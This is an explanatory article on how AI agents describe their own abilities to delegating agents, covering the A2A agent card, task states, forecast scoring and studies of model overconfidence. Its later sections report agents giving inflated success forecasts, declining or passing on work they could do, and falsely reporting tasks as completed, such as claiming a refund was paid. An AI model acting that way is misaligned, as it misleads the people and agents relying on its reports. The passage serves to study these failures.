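# How AI agents should describe their own competence when other agents delegate work to them

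## What does an agent tell another agent about its abilities?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal over many steps. It reads files, runs code and calls other programs, then uses the results to choose its next step. Agents now often pass parts of their work to other agents. The agent that hands over a task is the delegator, and the agent that takes it on is the subagent, whether both belong to one system or to different companies. An orchestrator is a delegator that divides a job among several subagents and combines their results.

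A delegator has to decide whether to give a subagent a task and, later, how far to rely on the result. Knowing how often the subagent succeeds at similar tasks would help with both decisions, but the delegator often has no such record and must rely on the subagent's description of its own abilities. How far the delegator should trust that description depends on how well agents know their own limits and on what they gain by sounding capable.

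The cloud data company Eon runs a system of this kind, described in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (2026). A root agent takes a question in plain language, picks a specialist agent, hands it the question and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run inside the same service, and three had to move out of it. One of the three cases was an agent that a customer's team might build and plug in, with source code that Eon will never see. At first, the root agent has little except that agent's description of itself to judge what it can do.

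### One task from request to result

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to release a new version of an online shop's checkout. The old version stores each customer's address as a single line of text, and the new one needs street, city and postcode in separate columns. The orchestrator asks a subagent that specialises in databases to write a migration script, a program that changes the structure of a database and moves the existing records into the new structure. Mistakes can be serious and hard to see, since a script can finish without an error message and still put ten thousand postcodes in the wrong column.

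The orchestrator first reads the descriptions of the agents it can reach. One description includes the line "writes and tests migration scripts for PostgreSQL", a common database system. This line is a capability claim, a standing statement about a kind of work. The subagent's developers published it before they had heard of this shop.

The orchestrator then sends the job itself, with the current table layout, the new layout and a sample of the records. The subagent can now look at the particular task and could reply with a success forecast, for instance that it has a 75% chance of converting every record correctly and that foreign addresses are the main risk. If the orchestrator tells it to go ahead, the subagent sends progress reports while it works. It reports that it has written the script, that it is testing the script on a copy of the database, and that it has found four hundred addresses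 without a postcode and needs to know what to do with them. Finally, it returns the script with a completion report, which covers what it did, what it tested and whether it thinks the result is right.

Capability claims, success forecasts, progress reports and completion reports are easy to confuse, and a delegator that confuses them will misjudge them. A capability claim covers a whole class of tasks, so it can be true in general and still tell the delegator almost nothing about how the agent will handle a database full of foreign addresses. The claim usually comes from the developers, while the model produces the success forecast after reading the request. An inflated claim may therefore reflect marketing, while an inflated forecast may reflect the model's poor self-knowledge. If the agent cannot write migration scripts at all, one attempt will show that the claim is false. But one failure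 does not refute a forecast of 75%, and the delegator needs a run of forecasts and outcomes to judge whether the agent's percentages are reliable. Progress reports rest on partial evidence and arrive while the delegator can still stop the work or add information. A completion report describes work already done, so in principle the delegator can check it by running the script on another copy of the database and counting the postcodes.

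### The agent card

The idea that agents should describe themselves to get work long predates language models. In the contract net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, one node in a computer network announced a task, other nodes that judged themselves suitable sent bids, and the first node awarded the contract to the bidder it preferred. A bid described the bidder's abilities relevant to the task, so it was closer to a success forecast than to a general advertisement.

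The Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, is a current standard for the same kind of exchange. Google announced it in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026), which lists 1.0.1 as the stable version in November 2026 and 1.1 as a release candidate. The text of version 1.0 had been frozen since 12 March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). More than 150 organisations back the protocol, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the cloud providers that have built in support for it.

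In A2A, the delegator is called the client and the subagent is called the remote agent. The designers deliberately made the remote agent opaque, so the client sees what the remote agent chooses to return but not its reasoning, memory or tools. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this suits companies that want to cooperate without showing each other their internals, but makes it harder to verify work and assign liability. Opacity also makes self-description more important, because the client can judge the remote agent only by its statements and results.

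The capability claim goes into the agent card, a short structured file that the remote agent publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. It contains the agent's name, a description, the provider, the addresses at which clients can reach it, the ways they must identify themselves, and a list called `skills`. A skill for the migration agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "schema-migration",
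  "name": "Schema migration",
  "description": "Writes and tests migration scripts for PostgreSQL.",
  "tags": ["database", "migration", "postgresql"],
  "examples": ["Split the address column into street, city and postcode"]
}
```

*Package lf.a2a.v1*, Google Cloud's reference to the A2A protocol's data structures, lists the fields an agent can use to describe a skill. The identifier, name, description and tags are required. Example requests, accepted input and output formats, and security requirements particular to the skill are optional. There is no standard field for how often the skill succeeds, how many attempts that claim is based on, or the conditions of any test. The reference describes skills as behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at", but it doesn't define "likely", which could mean 55% or 99.9%. Developers can write a success rate into the free-text description, but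 two developers may count success differently, and a delegator comparing their cards would have no way to tell.

Other parts of the card are stricter. Despite its name, the `capabilities` field covers features of the protocol, such as streaming updates, not competence. Ghumare calls this field a promise because an agent whose card does not declare push notifications must answer any request for them with a specific error. No comparable rule requires an agent to match the description of its skills. A card can also carry a cryptographic signature, which lets a client confirm who signed the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its claims are accurate.

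The descriptions nonetheless determine which agent gets work. Ghumare notes that a routing agent reads the skills when it chooses where to send a task, and considers the example requests "closer to product copy than to documentation". In Eon's system, an administrator supplies a new agent's address and credentials. The system then fetches the agent's card and turns its skills and examples into a tool description for the orchestrator's model, which can send the new agent the next question. Eon, which still runs version 0.3 of the protocol, later added a switch that separates agents the orchestrator may pick by itself from agents it may use only when a user names them.

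Developers often put very little on their agent cards. Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, reports that most of the companies covered in a series of articles publish a card with one generic skill, served by the host of their documentation. By contrast, in APIs.io's undated directory *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, one provider of company data lists 116 skills and a payments provider lists 80. Only 258 of the directory's 421 providers have cards that pass all its structural checks. Those checks show that another program can parse the card, but not that the agent can do any of the things listed on it. Xiong and colleagues count the validation of agent cards at scale among the protocol's open questions.

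### From acceptance to result

The remote agent can answer a client's request with a single message or open a task that the client can follow. A task is always in one of nine states, including a placeholder for "unspecified". The table lists the other eight and what each could mean for the migration script. A task in a final state accepts no further messages.

| State | Meaning | In the migration example |
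|---|---|---|
| Submitted | The agent has acknowledged the task | The subagent has the table layouts and has not begun |
| Working | The agent is processing the task | It is writing or testing the script |
| Input-required | The agent pauses because it needs more information | It asks what to do with addresses that have no postcode |
| Auth-required | The agent pauses because it needs credentials | It has no access to the test copy |
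| Completed (final) | The task has finished successfully | It returns the script |
| Failed (final) | The task has ended with an error | The script crashes on the test copy and the subagent cannot repair it |
| Canceled (final) | The task has stopped before completion | The orchestrator calls off the release |
| Rejected (final) | The agent has decided not to perform the task | The shop turns out to use a database system the subagent does not know |

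An agent that knows its limits will find the rejected state the most useful. The state already appears in version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, from 2025. An agent may reject a task at the outset or partway through, and the definition in Google Cloud's reference covers both an agent that "can't" proceed and one that "won't". The state alone therefore does not show whether the agent lacks the skill or its operator forbids the work. The agent can give its reason in a message attached to the status, but it chooses what to include.

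Rejection is final, so it suits tasks that the subagent could not do even with more help. If the subagent could do the job with a fuller sample of the records, input-required is better because it pauses the task while the orchestrator looks for one. According to Rijo, A2A handles negotiation and approval in the middle of a job through these pauses, so a subagent could also pause to give its 75% forecast and ask whether to go on.

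In A2A, the failed state means only that a task ended with an error. A task whose script crashes counts as failed, but if the script misplaces ten thousand postcodes without raising an error, a subagent that hasn't noticed the problem will mark the task completed. Both states record the remote agent's own view of its work. A2A has no state for work that is finished but doubtful, or for a task that an agent has accepted with a 60% chance of success.

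The protocol has a standard place for capability claims and at least a coarse one for progress and completion reports, but none for success forecasts. An agent can put a probability in the text of a message or in the optional free-form metadata of a task, message or result. Its developers can also define an extension, a supplement to the protocol that the agent's card announces. Eon did this because A2A had no adequate way to send the provenance of an answer, meaning the information a second person would need to check it. A similar extension for success forecasts looks technically easy, but it would only help delegators whose developers had agreed on what the numbers mean.

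By default, a client that sends a request receives no progress reports before the task reaches a final state or pauses. Ghumare thinks this is sensible for an answer that takes five seconds but bad for a research job that takes twenty minutes. To get updates sooner, the client must ask for an immediate return and then poll, keep a stream open, or register an address where the agent can send them. The Model Context Protocol, a related standard through which agents call tools, had a similar problem and now has an extension for slow calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension* (2026) includes database migration among the jobs that need it.

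### How to score a forecast

Suppose subagents attached a forecast to every task and a delegator recorded the outcomes. Two database agents each attempt ten migrations and succeed at six. Agent A forecasts a 60% chance of success every time. Agent B forecasts 95% for the six that succeed and 75% for the four that fail. It is not obvious which agent forecasts better, because forecasts can be good in more than one way.

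Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed success rates. Agent A is perfectly calibrated on these ten tasks: it said 60%, and 60% succeeded. Agent B is badly calibrated, since none of the tasks to which it gave 75% succeeded. A simple summary of the tilt is overconfidence, the mean stated probability minus the actual success rate. B's mean is (6 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.75)/10 = 0.87, so it is overconfident by 27 percentage points. (Language-model agents, too, mostly err in this direction.)

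Expected calibration error (ECE) is a finer measure. It is computed by grouping similar forecasts, taking the absolute gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each group, and averaging the gaps weighted by group size. For B this gives 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.33. This is higher than the overconfidence figure of 0.27 because B was slightly underconfident about its successes, which lowers the overconfidence figure but raises the ECE. The ECE also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. If all ten were in a single group, B's ECE would drop to 0.27.

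Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Six successes and four failures make 24 pairs. B ranks all 24 correctly and scores 1, while A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

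The Brier score measures both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24, and B scores (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.75²)/10 = 0.2265.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast on the six successes | 60% | 95% |
| Forecast on the four failures | 60% | 75% |
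| Overconfidence | 0 points | 27 points |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.2265 |

The two agents have nearly the same Brier score, but B's forecasts are far more useful to a delegator with a record of past forecasts and outcomes, because they distinguish the four migrations that will go wrong from the rest. The delegator can learn from the record that B's "95%" goes with success and its "75%" with failure, and read the first as 100% and the second as 0%. B's Brier score then falls to zero. A gives the same forecast for every migration, so a correction can only replace it with another single number, and 60% is already the best one available.

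A delegator that requires at least a 70% chance of success would run all ten migrations on B's raw forecasts and damage four databases. With the corrected forecasts, it would run only the six good scripts. With A's forecasts, it would run none, or all ten if it lowered its threshold to 50%. The correction requires a record of B's past forecasts and their outcomes, however. A delegator meeting B for the first time would be safer with A, whose flat 60% falls below the 70% threshold. Ten tasks are also far too few to fit a correction in practice. A longer history might show that the tasks B rates at 75% succeed 20% of the time rather than never, and the correction would hold only while the agent and its mix of tasks stayed much the same.

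The Brier score has one further property that matters when an agent knows that someone will score it. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. If the agent believes that it will succeed with probability q and reports r, its expected loss is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The report affects only the first term on the right, which has its minimum of zero when r = q. If an agent believes the probability is 60% but reports 90%, its expected loss rises from 0.24 to 0.33.

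Some natural-looking scores lack this property. If the loss were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome rather than its square, the same agent would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting its true 60% and only 0.40 by reporting 100%, so it would do better by claiming certainty. Even a proper score only gives an agent a reason to report its belief faithfully, whether or not that belief is correct. The proof also assumes that the agent's only goal is to minimise its expected loss, but a subagent in an open market may win more work by promising more.

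## How well do agents predict whether they will succeed?

Language models usually overestimate how often they will succeed. In three sets of experiments on coding and command-line work, published between December 2025 and October 2026, every model was overconfident on average before it started, one by 77 percentage points. Where researchers measured it, most models could still rank tasks by their chance of success somewhat better than random guessing would. Nearly all of this evidence comes from software tasks, because a test program can check whether an attempt succeeded. How well agents predict their success at research, planning or negotiation is much less clear.

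### Before the work starts

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench collection. They asked each model to state the probability that it would solve a problem in a single attempt, without solving it yet, and warned that failing after a prediction of success would be "a very costly mistake". The models attempted the problems in a separate run.

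Despite the warning, every model overestimated its success rate. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts carried some information about which tasks they could do. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general capability, and AUROC appeared to rise. The researchers found no such trend among the Llama or GPT models. But most Claude models still had lower AUROCs than several of the Llama and GPT models.

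Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had it, because a model could otherwise have solved the short problem in its reasoning and then reported on a finished solution instead of making a forecast. The results therefore describe snap judgements, while agents in practice often have time to think first.

Longer tasks avoid this difficulty, since no model can complete them by reasoning alone. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built on real software repositories, where a solution changes an average of 107 lines across about four files. A separate agent, the forecaster, ran on the same model as the worker and estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the forecaster could read the repository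 and its history but could not run or change anything. During the work, it saw the worker's steps so far at the quarter, half and three-quarter points. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the set of code changes). One version of this final review asked whether the patch was correct, and another told the forecaster to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

The table shows the mean forecast at each point, with the AUROC in brackets.

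| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
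| After, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Before the work began, the GPT and Claude forecasters predicted at least twice the true success rate. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could differ little between easy and hard tasks. GPT's AUROC of 0.62 is better than chance but a weak basis for deciding which tasks to delegate.

Small models may be worse at predicting whether they will succeed. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared two models small enough to run on a consumer device, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, a far larger model and one of the strongest with open weights. The tasks involved command-line work, such as configuring a system or repairing a repository. Each model estimated its probability of success five times from the instructions alone, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They then ran up to 32 attempts per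 task, which gives a much more reliable success rate than a single attempt.

| | Success on TBLite | Mean forecast | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on TBLite, the easier benchmark, and by 15 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Tmax-9B was overconfident by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell.

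A delegator choosing between the two small models would do badly if it picked the one with the higher forecast. Qwen3.5-9B gave higher forecasts than Tmax-9B on both benchmarks but succeeded less often on both. On one task, about authentication for a web service, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. But the comparison includes only one frontier model, so it can't show that large models in general forecast better than small ones.

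Prompting alone doesn't seem to fix the problem in small models. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, asked open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to choose between answering a question and passing it to a stronger system. No prompt they tried produced reliable choices, so they turned to training.

### While the work is under way

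Barkan and colleagues expected an agent's forecasts of its own success to improve as it worked on a task and learned more about it. They tested this on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported issue in a real repository. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls per task, each of which ran a command or a piece of code. After every call it estimated the probability that it would resolve the issue, and it gave a final estimate after submitting its solution. The study covered five OpenAI models and five Claude models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. The researchers told the models that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, rather than success at the task.

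All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of them, became much less so as it worked. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC, which measures how well their confidence separated successes from failures, rose during the early steps and then dropped below its starting value. This happened because their confidence first rose quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve, and then rose slowly on the failing tasks too. A delegator would have learned most from these models fairly early in the job. Most of the OpenAI models became better at telling successes from failures as they worked, but GPT-5.1 on medium reasoning effort did not.

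The experiment included two reasoning models from each company, and these could think before every estimate. They did about as well as the other models or worse, in both overconfidence and discrimination, although Barkan and colleagues had expected these models' training to encourage careful forecasts and the correction of mistakes.

In the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, confidence fell instead. It dropped over the course of the work in 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, a pattern the researchers call "cold feet". Claude's mean forecast fell from 58% at the first checkpoint to 17% at the last, ten points below its true success rate. The decline was poor evidence that the agents were noticing their mistakes, because forecasts fell on successful tasks too, and the averages for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell more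 on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points).

Gemini is a partial exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the next two, so its later forecasts may have contained some information about whether it would succeed. But it succeeded on only 22 of its 100 tasks, so the rise could also be luck.

Confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. The models and tasks differed, but the set-up probably matters too. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, which had just taken a step it presumably thought was sensible. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to inspect unfinished work, with a prompt that told it to consider signs of confusion. Unfinished work tends to look worse than finished work, whether or not it will turn out well. How a forecast changes during a task therefore seems to depend a good deal on who makes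 it and how the question is asked.

Another reason not to rely on doubt in the middle of a task is that its cause may be unclear. Suppose the migration agent's forecast falls from 75% to 40% halfway through the job. This could mean that the database is hard to convert, in which case the orchestrator should find a stronger agent, or only that this attempt has gone wrong, in which case it should tell the same agent to start again. An agent may be able to recognise a hard task but not a bad attempt, and an ordinary AUROC doesn't measure these abilities separately.

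*Continue or Restart?* (2026) isolates the second ability by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same coding task. It tested two outside predictors, a simple statistical model and a small neural network, on the first 20,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) of each attempt. Their AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.51, about the same as chance, for easy and hard tasks alike. An agent might know more about its own attempt than outside predictors can detect. But in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) found that even after training to forecast its own outcomes, an agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. *Last Step Matters* (2026) likewise finds that early signs of uncertainty do not predict failure on long research tasks, across 15 combinations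 of models and benchmarks.

### Why seeing the finished work did not help

In the final review of the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, the forecaster had the task, the repository and the complete patch, yet it distinguished success from failure less well than a forecaster that had seen no solution. The AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude.

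Their explanation is anchoring. A forecaster that sees only the task must think about what could make it difficult. Once it sees a patch, it can ask whether the patch looks reasonable, and a wrong patch from a competent model often does. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the worker might not know the exact internal name the browser engine uses. Afterwards, the reviewer saw plausible code and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

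The statistics are too weak to establish that agents' estimates separate successes from failures better before the work than after it. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before and from 0.42 to 0.67 after. The difference is not statistically significant for any single model. Kaddour and colleagues base their claim on the drop appearing in all three models, but this would happen by chance one time in eight if each model's score were independently as likely to rise as to fall.

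Barkan and colleagues, who used five times as many tasks, also provide evidence against a general rule that earlier forecasts are better. For four of their ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning), discrimination was significantly better after the work than at the first step. Several Claude Sonnet models also improved markedly when asked to reflect on what they had submitted. The two results may be compatible, because a forecaster that has explored the repository knows much more than an agent that has made one tool call. A delegator shouldn't assume that a forecast made after the work is better than a careful one made before it, or the reverse.

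The errors also leaned toward overconfidence. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks were below 30%. Asking several models did not help much either. If any forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success, all three models agreed before the work in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. An orchestrator that relied on such agreement among its subagents would have been wrong most of the time.

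Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered its forecasts by 13 to 15 points. In one case, a patch for the book catalogue Open Library added a missing identifier to the list of fields the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs read further, found that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. But in another of the paper's examples, the reviewer looking for bugs still gave a failing patch an 85% chance.

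Lower forecasts can improve calibration in two ways. They might fall by the same amount on every task, which helps only because the original forecasts were too high. Or they might fall more on the tasks that fail, which would mean the reviewer had found real problems. When GPT was told to look for bugs, its forecasts fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction did little more than subtract a constant. A delegator with past records could do that itself. When the researchers fitted GPT's ordinary forecasts to the actual outcomes, the expected calibration error fell to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug search. But forecasts with so little discrimination end up close to the average success rate after such a correction, much like Agent A's in the earlier example, so the low error makes them look more useful than they are.

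The other two models may have gained real information from the bug search. Gemini's forecasts fell by 18 points on failures and 5 on successes, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64, though neither increase is statistically significant. The bug search also cost more, at $0.52 per task compared with $0.23.

Kaddour and colleagues used 25 tasks to check whether the reviewers were too generous because they recognised their own model's style. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. The forecasts were overconfident in every pairing, so favouritism can't be the main cause.

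### Answering or passing the question on

All of the forecasts so far are numbers that models gave when asked. A model might have a better sense of its limits than it can express as a percentage, or it might give a sensible percentage and then ignore it when choosing what to do. When Barkan and colleagues offered models paid contracts, the models accepted or declined roughly as their stated probabilities implied. Researchers can also study what a model does without asking it for a number.

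*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts a method from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can skip a trial when they are unsure. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own mental states. In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. The model has already seen how the teammate did on similar questions. Ackerman also tested each model alone on all of the questions beforehand to find out which ones it could answer. A model that knows its limits should answer the questions it can and pass on the rest.

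Models can choose which questions to answer to some extent without any self-knowledge, by passing on those that look long or technical. Ackerman measured how closely a model's choice to answer a question matched whether it had answered correctly earlier, after controlling for surface features such as topic, length and rated difficulty. On this measure, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Many models scored above zero, but the highest score across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, and few models showed the ability on all four sets. More recent models tended to do better.

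Part of the weakness may come from the signal itself. Where the probabilities that models assign to possible answers were available, they separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75. The models also used misleading clues. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted whether a model would pass on a question were associated with better performance. For instance, several models passed more often on factual questions with numeric answers, although they were better than average at those.

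A bias for or against passing questions to a teammate also spoiled some of the results. OpenAI's models nearly always leaned towards answering themselves, and some models hesitated to pass a question even to a teammate that had got everything right so far. Ackerman suspects that post-training gave them this habit. A model with this habit would make a poor orchestrator even if it judged its own chances well.

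These choices had little practical value for the team. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 beat the simple rule of sending every question to whichever of the two players was better overall, by 5.4 points on a set of science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual ones. In most other cases, the team did substantially worse than the rule would have.

Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can predict the specific answer it would give. The model sees a question it has already answered and learns that its answer was wrong, but not what that answer was. To avoid repeating the mistake, it has to work out what it would have said. Several models changed their answers more often than they did after a neutral prompt, but at best about half as often as they should have. Only three OpenAI models showed a pattern on both sets of questions that simpler strategies could not explain. These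 were not the models that did best at delegating, so predicting one's own answer seems to be a separate skill from knowing how confident one is.

Moran and Whiting (2026) are more sceptical in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*. They asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared the models in pairs. If the models knew something about their own abilities, a model that said yes should have done better than one that said no to the same question. But after accounting for differences in overall ability, it was almost no more likely to do better. On factual questions, the models largely agreed on which questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes. A yes from Claude, for example, predicted Gemini's results about as well as Claude's own.

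Mathematics looked like an exception because the reasoning models solved the problems when asked whether they could solve them, which Moran and Whiting do not count as self-knowledge. A delegator may not mind how an agent makes its forecast. A trial run works well for a short problem, but it doesn't help with a job that takes hours.

Ackerman's positive result and this negative one can both be right. Ackerman removed the effect of how hard a question looks to people, but a question can also be hard for language models in general for reasons people don't notice. A model that has picked up on those reasons would score above zero in the Delegate Game without knowing anything special about itself. That shared sense of difficulty is still useful to an orchestrator with one subagent, but far less useful for choosing between two, because their forecasts are mostly about the task.

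A model's answers to other questions may predict its success better than the probability of success it states. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models about several aspects of 38 tasks, including how much effort a task would take and whether they were able to do it. In most settings, those two answers predicted failure at least as well as stated confidence did. Moran and Whiting found something similar in the text that models wrote before answering yes or no. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple statistical model based on surface features of this text predicted success better than the yes or no answer did.

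### Agents that claim too little

An agent can also underclaim, or deny abilities that it has. A subagent that rejects a migration it could have done wastes the delegator's time or causes the job to go to a more expensive agent. This error is hard to find in ordinary records because a declined task leaves no attempt to judge. To measure underclaiming, a researcher must have the agent attempt the tasks it said it could not do.

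The Delegate Game allows this because every model had answered the questions beforehand. An interim report on the same experiments, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept too many. The pattern was much the same when models had no teammate and could skip questions instead, so overrating the teammate does not fully explain why some models passed too often. These models may underestimate themselves, or they may judge their chances correctly and demand too much certainty before they answer.

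Agents may also reveal doubt by using tools they don't need. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) describes models that called an external tool for questions they could answer unaided. The usual success rate did not reflect these unnecessary calls because the final answers were right. This is weak evidence of underclaiming, since checking a correct answer can be sensible when the tool uses few resources.

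The coding experiments showed only scattered signs of underclaiming. Claude Opus 4.5's forecasts late in a task were ten points too low on average, and about one forecast in nine for a successful task was below 30%. Neither Barkan and colleagues nor Kaddour and colleagues set out to study underclaiming, and the errors they found were mainly overestimates. The evidence is too limited to say how often working agents turn down jobs they could do, but it would be a mistake to assume that every agent needs its forecasts lowered.

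### Have more capable models become better forecasters?

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models predict their own success better. In the short Python tasks, more capable Claude models did better, but Llama and GPT models showed no trend. Newer models did better in Ackerman's game. In the longer experiment, however, only the weakest model became much less overconfident, and reasoning gave no advantage. Yang and colleagues provide a fairly clean test of size, because their untrained models include four versions of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On mathematics, these models' choices between solving and delegating scored 0.53, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51 out of a perfect 1, from the smallest model to the largest.

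An agent's overconfidence can fall without its self-knowledge improving. If an agent always forecasts 80%, its overconfidence is 40 points when it succeeds at 40% of its tasks and 10 points when it succeeds at 70%. A similar effect explains much of the difference in overconfidence between small and large models on TBLite, where GLM-5.2's success rate was 31 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's but its mean forecast was only about 6 points higher. This kind of improvement can disappear when delegators give a stronger agent harder work. Discrimination is a better test of self-knowledge because it does not automatically improve when an agent succeeds more often. The evidence that discrimination has improved is limited to the Claude models in the Python tasks and the modest trend in the Delegate Game.

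Experience does not reliably solve the problem either. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that models can accurately repeat performance figures they are given, but struggle to judge their abilities reliably from their own interactions. In the contract experiment by Barkan and colleagues, some models became less overconfident after seeing their failures and others did not.

The models in these forecasting experiments are also no longer the strongest. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) covers newer ones, including Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7, but it examines what agents report after they stop working. Those reports differ greatly between models, so forecasts from late-2026 models may well be better or worse than those of their predecessors.

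For the models that researchers have tested, always assuming an agent's average success rate would have produced smaller errors on average than relying on the agent's own forecasts. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, this constant forecast would have a Brier score, where lower is better, of about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores from the models' own forecasts, made before or after the work, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. On TBLite, the constant would score about 0.20 for GLM-5.2, which scored 0.21 with its own forecasts, while the two small models trailed the constant by much more. A delegator needs a record of similar work to use the constant, and it can't show which tasks will fail.

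## Can a subagent's report that the work is done be trusted?

A completion report, unlike a forecast, is either true or false when the subagent makes it, and the delegator could check it against the work. The delegator often doesn't, because checking takes time and it delegated to save time. It may then have only the report to rely on.

How much a subagent's report can be trusted depends heavily on the task. In one large set of customer-service tests, about 7% of agents' claims of success were false. On web tasks that researchers had deliberately made difficult, more than half of the runs that agents reported as finished had failed.

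### Failures reported as successes

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines a false success as a claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has paid a $686 refund, but the database has no record of it. Advani studied existing records of agents' attempts at two benchmarks.

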